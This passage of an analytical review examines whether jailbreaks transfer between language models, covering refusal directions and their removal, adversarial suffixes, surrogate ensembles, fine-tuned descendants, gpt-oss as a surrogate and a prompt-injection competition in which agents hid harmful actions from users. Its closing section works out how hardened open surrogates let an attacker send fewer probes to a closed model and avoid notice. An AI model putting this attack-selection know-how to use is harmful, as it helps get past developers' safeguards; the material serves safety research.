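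Distillation works for an attacker who can obtain a target's answers, whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters much more for premise 3, which concerns models that become similar without copying each other. If distillation helps attackers mainly by copying a particular model's habits, independently trained models could converge without becoming better surrogates for one another.

### Personas and ciphers

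Among the 33 strategies, persona-style jailbreaks, which put a request into a role or a plausible story, transferred far more often than cipher-based ones, which encode or scramble the request. Angell and colleagues argue that this is because prompts in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

A simpler possible explanation for the contrast is that ciphers transfer badly because models differ in their ability to read them. A model has to decode a cipher before it can give a harmful answer, and many models can't do so reliably. In one example from Angell's talk, the model misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and offered harmless advice. The judge would give such an answer a low score even though the model never refused.

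Personas were also the most successful strategies overall. If a jailbreak works on most models, it will seem to transfer between almost any two of them, whether or not they are similar. To show that shared representations explain the difference, a study would have to compare personas and ciphers with equal success rates and check whether similarity predicts transfer better for the personas.

Not all personas transfer widely, either. Angell estimated that AIM worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. He also said that optimised suffixes transferred less well than Zou and colleagues had reported. He thinks different jailbreaks probably exploit different weaknesses. In his view, suffixes seem to suppress the refusal direction, while personas may exploit a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless.

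Some evidence suggests that different jailbreaks work through a common mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from a model's activations under one class of jailbreak and used it to make jailbreaks of quite different classes less effective. Jailbreaks that share a final step inside a model could still transfer at different rates, because a prompt can reach that step only if the model can interpret it.

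### How the result fits the proof about identical functions

Gupta and colleagues prove that functional similarity is enough for a typed jailbreak to transfer, which seems to leave little for representational similarity to explain.

The two results are compatible. If the two networks in the proof differ only by a rotation, every prompt has the same neighbours in both, so neighbour overlap is perfect and typed jailbreaks transfer perfectly.

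Other transformations do change the neighbours. Suppose a network places three prompts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first prompt's nearest neighbour is the second. If another network triples the first coordinate, the second prompt moves to (3, 0) and the third becomes the nearest. That network can cancel the change by dividing the matching weights in its next layer by three, which leaves every output unchanged. Such a pair of networks would have low overlap but perfect transfer. This may partly explain why some dissimilar pairs in the study had high transfer scores.

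The reverse case, in which two models share representations but use them differently, is a bigger problem for the claim that shared representations cause transfer. A listener at Angell's talk gave the example of a Llama model before and after refusal training, which would hardly change its representations of ordinary prompts but would completely change its refusals. Angell agreed that such a counterexample could be constructed. He also argued that the correlation is more impressive because it was found using similarity on harmless prompts, a weaker measure than similarity on harmful ones would be. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't remove the counterexample. All 20 models had already had safety training, so they could not have included such a pair.

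Neighbour overlap may also have predicted transfer because it partly reflects how the models will respond. The researchers computed it from activations late in the network at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Two models that group prompts alike at that point may be preparing similar kinds of answer. Neighbour overlap would then be a rough measure of functional similarity, which the proof requires.

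One can also compare models by their behaviour. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts how susceptible models are to jailbreaks from how similarly they behave to models that researchers have already tested. If behavioural similarity predicts transfer as accurately as internal similarity does, there is less reason to think that the internal geometry itself matters. Testing both measures on the same pairs of models would help to decide whether it does.

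In a later version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, Gupta and colleagues argue that text attacks also transfer because text enters models through a shared tokenizer, the component that splits it into tokens. But Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the model families that Angell and colleagues compared, use different tokenizers. They do share the written language, and training on similar text may teach them to respond to it in similar ways.

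### What would follow for future models

If similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer and models continue to converge, more pairs of models, including pairs from different companies, would reach the level of similarity at which the study found no weak transfer. An attacker could then test jailbreaks on an open model and predict more confidently which would work on others. Large open models would probably be the most useful for this, because the relation between similarity and transfer was tightest among large models and the largest student gained the most from distillation. Angell thought the student's size probably mattered more than the teacher's.

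Even then, jailbreaks need not succeed more often, because similarity affects whether two models fail on the same prompts, not how many prompts they fail on. If developers made all their models more robust in similar ways, an open model's failures would predict a closed model's very well, but both models would have few failures. The student that learned to resist AIM is a small example of models becoming more alike by becoming safer.

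The study also gives no threshold of similarity above which transfer is certain. J rarely exceeded 0.5, even within families, so nobody knows how well jailbreaks transfer between models that share 80 or 90 of 100 neighbours. Distillation raised J for the Gemma pair only to 0.42. Convergence through ordinary training might stop at a similar level or continue well past it.

### Why the data don't settle the case of closed systems

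Every target in the study was an open-weight, text-only model, and the researchers attacked the models directly, with no filters or account rules. An attacker choosing among several open models can't use J to find the one most similar to a closed target, because J depends on the target's activations, which are hidden.

Distillation is the method here that an attacker could most easily apply to closed models, because it needs only answers to harmless questions. But the students had between about two fifths and nine tenths as many parameters as their teachers, and an open model that one attacker can afford to retrain may be much further behind the best closed models. Distillation between two Llama models also produced no gain, which suggests that the method has limits.

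Angell and colleagues in effect ran the distillation experiment that Zou and colleagues proposed for Claude and GPT-4, but with open models as the teachers. Their results make it more likely that distillation would work on closed models, at least when the student is large enough to imitate its teacher well. How much an attacker would gain depends on how a closed model's refusals differ from those of the open models in the study, which can't be measured by similarity on harmless prompts.

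## Whether refusal mechanisms converge too

Premise 4 is that convergence extends to the safeguards of closed systems. Testing this requires evidence about refusal itself, not just similarity on harmless prompts. Some researchers compare what happens inside models when they refuse, and others compare which jailbreaks work on which models. So far, the internal comparisons suggest much more overlap between models than the jailbreak comparisons do.

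### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each one they computed

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

The vector r is the model's refusal direction. An activation's *projection*, or how far it extends along r, roughly controls refusal. When the researchers removed this component from the activations, the models answered many harmful requests they had refused before. When they added r to the activations on harmless instructions, the models began refusing those too. One Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

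Some jailbreaks seem to act on the same refusal direction. On a small Qwen model, a random suffix left the projection of harmful requests onto this direction high, while an adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The adversarial suffix also drew the model's attention away from the request and towards the suffix itself. The test covered only one adversarial suffix on one model. If other suffixes work the same way and models share a refusal direction, a suffix that suppresses it in an open model might also suppress its counterpart in a closed one.

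Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with a common core. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models recognise harm and refuse through separable mechanisms. A jailbroken model may therefore still recognise a request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that, in five model families, the directions for recognising harm and for refusing diverge in certain layers. Two models could thus recognise harm in the same way but differ in how reliably that recognition leads to a refusal.

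Removing the direction doesn't have the same effect in every model. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), removing it lowered refusals in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama models, but raised them in Qwen and Gemma models. Arditi and colleagues had found that removing it lowered refusals in earlier Qwen and Gemma models, so the result may depend on the model version or on how researchers extract the direction. Arditi and colleagues also cautioned that r might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

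### Carrying the direction between models

Two models' internal spaces may be rotated relative to each other, so researchers need to translate between them before comparing refusal directions.

In *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, Cristofano (2026) described one model's refusal direction as a mixture of 20 concepts, such as mathematics, negation and legal language, then rebuilt the mixture from a second model's own representations of those concepts. Across eight pairs of models, suppressing the rebuilt direction cut the second model's refusal rate from 92–99% to 0–14%. In one pair that he examined closely, suppressing a random direction lowered the rate by about two percentage points, and suppressing a mixture for mathematics didn't lower it.

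The list of concepts weakens this result because it includes harmful requests and stock refusals. The method records the second model's activations on examples of both, so the direction attributed to the first model may contain some of the second model's own refusal signal.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) transferred refusal directions from transformers, the usual design for language models, to models with different designs. Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 don't use attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different words, and Zamba2 uses it only in part.

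Bosco and Srinivasan first translated directions from one model to the other with a flexible linear map, fitted to both models' activations on the same harmful and harmless prompts. Such a map can make unrelated directions appear to match. In two dimensions, for example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, 0) turns almost every direction into the horizontal one. If the second model's refusal direction happens to be horizontal, nearly any direction from the first model will appear to match it. Bosco and Srinivasan saw a milder version of this, in which even random directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the second model's refusal direction after translation.

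The researchers therefore repeated the test with a rotation, which keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular and so can't turn many unrelated directions towards refusal at once. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers before and after they removed the rotated direction, and after they removed a random direction rotated the same way.

| Model receiving the direction | Source | Before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
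|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba part | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, so the imported direction worked just as well. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where a random direction produced much of the effect, and for Zamba2's attention part.

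The rotation test is stricter than the flexible map, but it isn't conclusive. A rotation can still map any single direction onto any other, and this one was fitted to prompts that differed mainly in whether they were harmful. It also worked only after the researchers rescaled each dimension of both models' activations, so the full translation involves some stretching. The test best supports the claim that these models separate harmful from harmless requests in corresponding ways, and that this separation helps control refusal.

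### The same direction, but different jailbreaks

A model turns a jailbreak prompt into activations, whose projection on the refusal direction influences whether it refuses. The translation experiments lowered this projection directly, which weakened refusal in both models. But a jailbreak prompt transfers only if the same text lowers the projection in both.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied both steps in the same models. They started from one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had already put through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Those researchers had used 25 different datasets and pretrained three models on each, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then gave two copies of each model the same safety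 training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they sampled 20 answers from every model and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. A model's rates across all the prompts form its jailbreak profile.

| What the two models share | Correlation between profiles | Prompts that nearly always work on one and also on the other | Success of one model's best tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first |
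|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Repeating the pretraining causes most of the drop, and changing the data as well adds little. Even when a run was repeated from the same random seed, its models agreed with those from the original run only slightly more than models from separate runs usually do. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run.

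The last column of the table is less reassuring for defenders. Some templates work on nearly every model, so an attacker with a large collection of strong prompts would lose little by switching models. Models from separate runs differ far more in which combinations of template and request get through. When Chang and colleagues removed the effects of each template's general strength and each request's difficulty, the gap in correlation between models that shared a run and models that didn't grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

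The models' internal refusal mechanisms looked much more alike. The refusal directions of separate runs were almost at right angles, but after a rotation, one run's direction worked in another run's model in 11 of 12 cases. On average it had about 90% of the effect of the model's own direction. Even so, the jailbreaks that worked differed between models. Chang and colleagues add that the imported direction is "not shown to be the target's own". For some of the models, the match depended largely on the formatting tokens that every prompt shares.

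They then tested how much of the difference between profiles comes from the first step. For each prompt, they changed one model's projection on its refusal direction to match that of a model from a separate run. This closed about 48% of the gap between the two models' profiles, where closing the whole gap would mean agreeing as closely as models from the same run do. Assigning the projections to the wrong prompts made the profiles less alike. About half of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how strongly each prompt projects onto the refusal direction, and the rest from something the projection doesn't capture.

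These models are small and come from one family. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. The average failure rate was 53% by its labels, but an audit of those labels suggested 28%. The difference between shared and separate runs remained when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a refusal direction extracted in one language also controlled refusal in other languages within the same model. Translated jailbreaks still worked because the models often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English.

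### What predicts whether a suffix will work

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured which properties are associated with successful transfer. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, so most of the study concerns transfer between requests within a single model.

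Let a be the model's activation on a request, a′ its activation once the suffix is added, and r the refusal direction. The researchers measured three quantities:

- **Refusal connectivity**, a·r, is how strongly the request registers as one to refuse before any suffix.
- **Suffix push**, a·r − a′·r, is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

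They estimated the effects of all three together and tested separately whether a suffix transfers better between requests with similar meanings. The table converts each estimate into the factor by which the odds of success change when that property rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

| Property | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Vicuna (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
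| Suffix push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Refusal connectivity | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Similar meaning (separate test) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Multiplying the odds of success by 21 would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. Push mattered most in every model except Vicuna, where the request's initial connection to refusal mattered more. Similarity of meaning had little effect.

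Push is measured just before the model begins its answer, so it may partly reflect that the model is already going to comply. Two experiments tested whether changing these properties changes the outcome. When the researchers made the suffix search on Llama 3.2 favour a larger push, success across requests rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. Rewording requests to weaken their connection to refusal also helped, but the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18. The effects are in the expected direction but much smaller than the table might suggest.

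Suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen more often than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Push again predicted which transfers to Qwen succeeded, but so few transfers to Llama 3.2 succeeded that no property had a significant effect.

A suffix can suppress refusal much more in one model than in another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) optimised one suffix to suppress refusal across many prompts on Gemma 2 (2B). The suffix produced harmful answers to 10 of the 22 requests used to optimise it, but to only 2 of the same requests on the similarly sized Gemma 1.1.

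### The failed transfers of 2024

The best-known evidence against shared safeguards comes from an earlier study, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024; later retitled). The researchers repeated Zou and colleagues' suffix search and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. The suffixes worked on some models, such as Guanaco, but produced no additional harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Llama 2.

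Meade and colleagues traced the difference to the method of safety training. Gemma and Llama 2 had learned through *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The more vulnerable models had learned through *fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuned models could look just as safe in ordinary tests. The researchers fine-tuned one on answers from the Llama 2 chat model, and it gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests. But it lacked Llama 2's resistance to attack, and a suffix search broke it within a few steps.

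Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models trained by both methods, including Gemma and Llama 2, so the lack of such a direction under one method can't explain why the training method matters. Models can therefore have the same basic mechanism but differ greatly in how easily a suffix disables it.

The failures to transfer are weaker evidence that refusal mechanisms differ than they first appeared. On the preference-optimised models, the search often failed even on the surrogate. Suffixes made on the larger Llama 2 model raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points, and a suffix that barely works on its surrogate can't show much about shared weaknesses. Meade and colleagues tested only one attack method and didn't claim that transferable suffixes were impossible. *ECHO* (2026) reports substantial transfer with a newer search, both between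 model families and in both directions between the same two sizes of Llama 2. Part of the early failure came from the search method, as it did with targeted attacks on images.

### Whether shared training brings safeguards together

Developers increasingly use the same training methods and public safety datasets, and some train their models on answers from other developers' models. *ECHO* suggests that shared safety training explains why its attacks transferred within the Llama 2 family. But models from one family also tend to share pretraining data and design, so this result can't show whether safety training was the cause.

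Chang and colleagues' results suggest that training on the same data isn't enough to give models the same weaknesses. Data had a much larger effect on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed on, and accounted for about half of the variation in failure rates between models. Companies with similar data could therefore build similarly robust models that still fail on different prompts.

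The effect of shared safety training is harder to judge, because nearly all the comparisons were between models with the same safety training. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with other safety data, and models from separate pretraining runs still differed by about as much. But they again compared models trained on the same safety data, so the result doesn't show whether two different datasets would leave a model with the same weaknesses.

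A direct test would apply each of several kinds of safety training separately to several pretrained models and compare the resulting weakness profiles. If common safety training makes weaknesses more similar, models from separate pretraining runs should have more similar profiles when they share that training than when they don't. Adding preference optimisation and fine-tuning as separate conditions would show whether the method matters as well as the data.

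Premise 4 also implies that profiles should become more alike as models grow. For separate runs on the same data, Chang and colleagues found correlations of 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. Three runs at each size are too few to establish a trend, and all these models are tiny by current standards. Larger experiments would be expensive because each size needs several complete pretraining runs.

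Comparing profiles doesn't require access to a model's activations, so outsiders could do it for closed models too. With 50 random jailbreak prompts, Chang and colleagues matched a model to its pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. Researchers could give one fixed set of prompts to successive open and closed models and see whether their profiles grow more alike, although filters outside a closed model would affect its results.

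## Which open models make good surrogates

Outsiders can't measure how closely an open model's internal representations match a closed one's, so an attacker has to choose surrogates by properties that are easier to check. Researchers have studied three: how many open models the attacker uses at once, how well those models resist attack, and whether they share a developer or an ancestor with the target.

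### Several surrogates at once

An attack that has to work on several models can't rely on a quirk of just one. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a method in 2016, when they were trying to make targeted images transfer between classifiers. Suppose the attacker has k surrogates, and surrogate i gives the attacker's chosen label a probability of pᵢ. The search looks for the altered image that minimises

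−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ) + λ × (size of the change)

where the weights α add up to 1 and λ sets the penalty for large changes. The researchers used equal weights and set λ to zero, so the search simply pushed the average probability as high as it could.

VGG-16's decision region had a small hole, described earlier, where only that network got the answer wrong. If VGG-16 is the only surrogate, an image in such a hole counts as a success. With three other surrogates, VGG-16 can contribute at most a quarter of the average, so the search has to find changes that also affect the others. The surrogates don't all have to agree, though; if three give the chosen label a score of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is still 0.75. In the experiments, individual surrogates gave the chosen label between 63% and 99% of the time.

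Liu and colleagues left out each of their five networks in turn and attacked it with images made on the other four.

| Target | Chosen label, one surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The images made on four networks differed more from the originals, by about 30 brightness levels per pixel instead of 23, but larger changes hadn't helped when there was only one surrogate. Non-targeted images made on four surrogates fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with a smaller change than before. Clarifai, a commercial classifier, gave 18% of the ensemble's targeted images a label close to the chosen one, up from 2% with VGG-16 alone, and gave 76% a label unrelated to the true content, up from 57%.

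Similarity of design may explain part of this, along with the number of surrogates. The ensemble used against each ResNet contained two other ResNets, while the ensembles used against VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the hardest targets, contained no network of the same design.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team, went up to 64 surrogates in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They changed 100 photographs by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel and tried to make other classifiers see a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. The results roughly followed

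success rate = a × log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, a depends on the target model, and C depends on details such as the chosen label. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains no more than going from one to two. The formula must fail eventually, since no rate can exceed 100%. With only a few surrogates, success also varied a lot with which models the researchers happened to pick.

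Chuan Liu and colleagues explain the improvement by treating surrogates as a random sample from a population of models. As the sample grows, the best image for the sample approaches the best image for the whole population, and the gap in average loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of surrogates. The argument assumes that the models are drawn independently from that population, but the researchers concede that theirs were not, because all of them had learned from ImageNet. The assumption is even weaker for closed models. Adding open surrogates brings an attacker closer to the best attack on open models, but a closed model whose developer trains it differently may not belong to that population.

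Adding surrogates can even stall a simple search. The 2016 study found that different networks' gradients are almost at right angles. Averaging many such gradients produces a weak one that gives the search little direction. The logarithmic trend appeared only with search methods that reduce the conflict between gradients.

The paper's best-known result comes from attacks on commercial chat models of 2024. The surrogates were 12 open versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. An attack counted as successful if the chat model mentioned the chosen object when describing the picture.

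| Chosen object | GPT-4o, change of up to 8 levels | GPT-4o, up to 16 levels | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 91% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 80% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 79% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 74% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 42% |

The paper's figure of over 90% on GPT-4o holds for three of the five objects, and only with the larger change. More importantly, the attacks made GPT-4o misdescribe images rather than jailbreaking it, so its refusals played no part. The noise also looked more like the chosen object as the number of surrogates grew. An attack that amounts to a faint picture of a cat should transfer, because every good vision model can recognise cats.

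Adding surrogates has not helped image jailbreaks in the same way. Even with eight surrogates, the search that Schaeffer and colleagues ran still exploited the models' quirks. For text jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues got mixed results when they added Guanaco to Vicuna. The scaling law is good evidence about images that make models misidentify objects, but there is little reason yet to assume it holds for jailbreaks.

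### Surrogates that resist attack

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found that an image classifier is a better surrogate when it is slightly robust to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, they trained several copies of ResNet-50 on adversarial examples, each with a different limit on how much the images could be changed. They then used each copy to attack ordinary classifiers with other architectures, changing images by a Euclidean distance of at most 2.

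Targeted attack images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 rarely worked on the other classifiers. Targeted attacks succeeded far more often when the surrogate had been made robust to changes of only about 1/16 of a unit. Non-targeted attacks succeeded slightly more often at that level of robustness, then less often as the surrogate became more robust.

The explanation builds on the brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues described. One classifier might recognise dogs partly by the texture of their noses, while another might rely on a different small detail. Springer and colleagues argue that light adversarial training steers a classifier away from such details and towards patterns that more classifiers share. To test this, they built images that kept only the features one classifier used, then showed them to a separately trained ordinary ResNet-50. It correctly labelled 58.3% of the images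 built from another ordinary classifier, 79.9% of those from a slightly robust one, and 56.3% of those from a very robust one. Springer and colleagues suspect that a very robust classifier ignores some useful patterns that ordinary classifiers depend on.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from a public competition in *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, web page or code file, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

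The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each of them once on the other models.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

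Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to overcome strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses. They support this with a group of nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

But selection could produce much the same table. Suppose an attack works whenever its strength exceeds a model's threshold. Attacks that beat the model with the highest threshold will then beat all the others, while most attacks that beat an easy model will fail on harder ones. Attacks on a robust model would transfer better because only strong attacks beat it, not because targeting it made them stronger. This simple account predicts that attacks that beat Opus will work on every model, but some failed on other models. Chance explains some of these failures,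 since many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had already beaten.

The rows also cover different scenarios. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those were probably among the easier ones on any model. The organisers took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so the 276 attacks on Qwen must come from at least 31 scenarios, including many in which nobody beat Opus. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, so some of the 44 attacks on Opus may have been adapted from attacks on weaker models.

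Researchers could separate cause from selection by hardening one language model to several degrees, attacking each version with the same effort, and trying every resulting prompt on the same targets, including prompts that failed on the surrogate. Springer and colleagues came close to this design with images, so their study, though smaller, is better evidence that robustness itself improves a surrogate. Prompts that fail on the surrogate may still work on other models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, found that several methods succeeded more often on the target than on the model used to write the prompts, probably because the latter was more capable or better defended.

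### Relatives of the target

Companies often build products by fine-tuning a public model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) tested whether these products inherit the public model's weaknesses. They took open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and fine-tuned each on five sets of harmless examples covering general instructions, code and mathematics.

Suffixes made on a model's direct ancestor transferred better than suffixes made on any other model tested. Zou and colleagues' search produced suffixes that worked on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 88 of 250 harmful requests. Between 68 and 78 of the 250 suffixes worked on each of the five descendants.

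Tan and colleagues then attacked the same descendants with an improved search, using different surrogates. They counted an attack only if it worked on both the surrogate and the target.

| Surrogate | Success on five descendants of Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B), the direct ancestor | 54–69% |
| Llama 2 (13B), same developer and generation | 1–4% |
| Llama 3 (8B), same developer | 0–3% |
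| DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen models | 0–2% |

Sharing weights made a very large difference to transfer, while sharing a developer made almost none, even within one generation of models. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models from the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same prompts. Adding up to 2,000 examples of safe behaviour to the fine-tuning data only reduced the attack success rate on one descendant from nearly 60% to a little over 42%.

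The absolute rates are somewhat inflated, because the improved search could test suffixes on the target and stop when one worked. The models are also small and old, and each descendant was trained for only one pass over its new data. Longer training might erase more of the inherited weaknesses.

The same study shows that using a surrogate related to the target can help more than adding another surrogate. With the original search, suffixes made on both Llama 2 and its descendant Vicuna worked 40.2% of the time on Llama 2's other descendants, compared with 24.4% for suffixes made on Llama 2 alone. On Llama 3's descendants, suffixes from the same pair worked 0.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% for suffixes made on Llama 3.

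Two less closely related models may still fail on the same requests, even if a given suffix doesn't work on both. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) provide data on this in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*. They made separate suffixes for each of four models and counted a request as successful if at least one model complied. One can calculate from the individual success rates how often at least one model would comply if the models failed independently.

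| Group | Most vulnerable model alone | Expected if failures were independent | Observed for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models from different families | 46.2% | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| Four Llama models | 28.8% | 56.6% | 39.3% |

The Llama models' failures overlapped far more than those of the mixed group. An attacker who fails on one Llama model therefore gains less by switching to another, but a successful attack gives a better idea of which requests might work on the other Llama models.

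Xiang and colleagues also tried to match closed vision-language models with open relatives, pairing Qwen-VL-Max, GLM-4V-Plus and Gemini 1.5 Pro with open models from the same developers. They report that these pairings beat random ones. Their attacks succeeded 51%, 61% and 46% of the time, respectively. OpenAI had no suitable open model, so they paired GPT-4o with the academic model MiniGPT-4 and reached 55%. A shared developer was evidently not necessary, though MiniGPT-4 is indirectly linked to OpenAI because it builds on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

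### gpt-oss as a surrogate

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. This gave attackers a fairly robust surrogate from a developer of leading closed models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the models resist known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, but similar resistance doesn't show that attacks would transfer between gpt-oss and o4-mini.

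*ContextualJailbreak* tested transfer among the two gpt-oss models and two others. The table ranks the models from easiest to hardest to break, by their average over five attack methods.

| Attack developed on | Success on Qwen3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | gpt-oss (20B) | gpt-oss (120B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
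| gpt-oss (120B) | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

Attacks on stronger models often carry over to weaker ones, as the paper concludes, but attacks on weaker models often carried over better. The hardest surrogate to attack, in the bottom row of the table, has the lowest figure in both the Qwen and Llama columns. The larger gpt-oss model was the best surrogate only for the smaller gpt-oss model, which was also the best surrogate for it. Overall, the table fits an explanation based on model family better than one based on the surrogate's robustness.

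That seems to conflict with the near-zero transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2. The kind of attack may explain the difference, since these prompts were readable text, while Tan and colleagues used optimised suffixes. The gpt-oss models may also resemble each other more than the Llama 2 models do.

The 40 most harmful attacks that *ContextualJailbreak* developed on the larger gpt-oss model had a success rate of 90% on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rates were much lower on Anthropic's models, at 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. A shared developer can't fully explain the transfer, because gpt-oss is an OpenAI model and the attacks worked as well on Google's model as on GPT-5.

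A better test would use an unrelated surrogate against the same targets. *JailBound* (2026) offers a rough comparison. Its attacks from a Qwen model succeeded about 30% to 36% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and more often on Gemini models. In the other study, which used an OpenAI surrogate, GPT-5 was no harder to break than Gemini 3 Flash. This is at best a hint that attacks transfer better between related models, because the two studies used different attacks and mostly different targets.

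### Hardened surrogates

Hardening an open model makes attacks on it rarer. But if robust surrogates do yield attacks that transfer better, whether robustness causes this or only selects for it, a larger share of the remaining attacks may work on other models.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 8% of attempts break an ordinary open model, and 5% of those successful attacks also break a closed one. Out of 1,000 attempts, the attacker gets four attacks that work on the closed model. If hardening the open model cuts the first rate to 1% and raises the second to 50%, the attacker gets five, but sends the closed model only two candidates per success instead of 20. This lowers the risk of detection, because the closed model's operator may notice failed attacks, while attempts on the open model are private.

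Extra attempts on the open model also require fairly few resources. *ContextualJailbreak* succeeded on every request against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model within 10 attempts. Against the larger gpt-oss model, it succeeded on 40% of requests within 10 attempts and 90% within 100.

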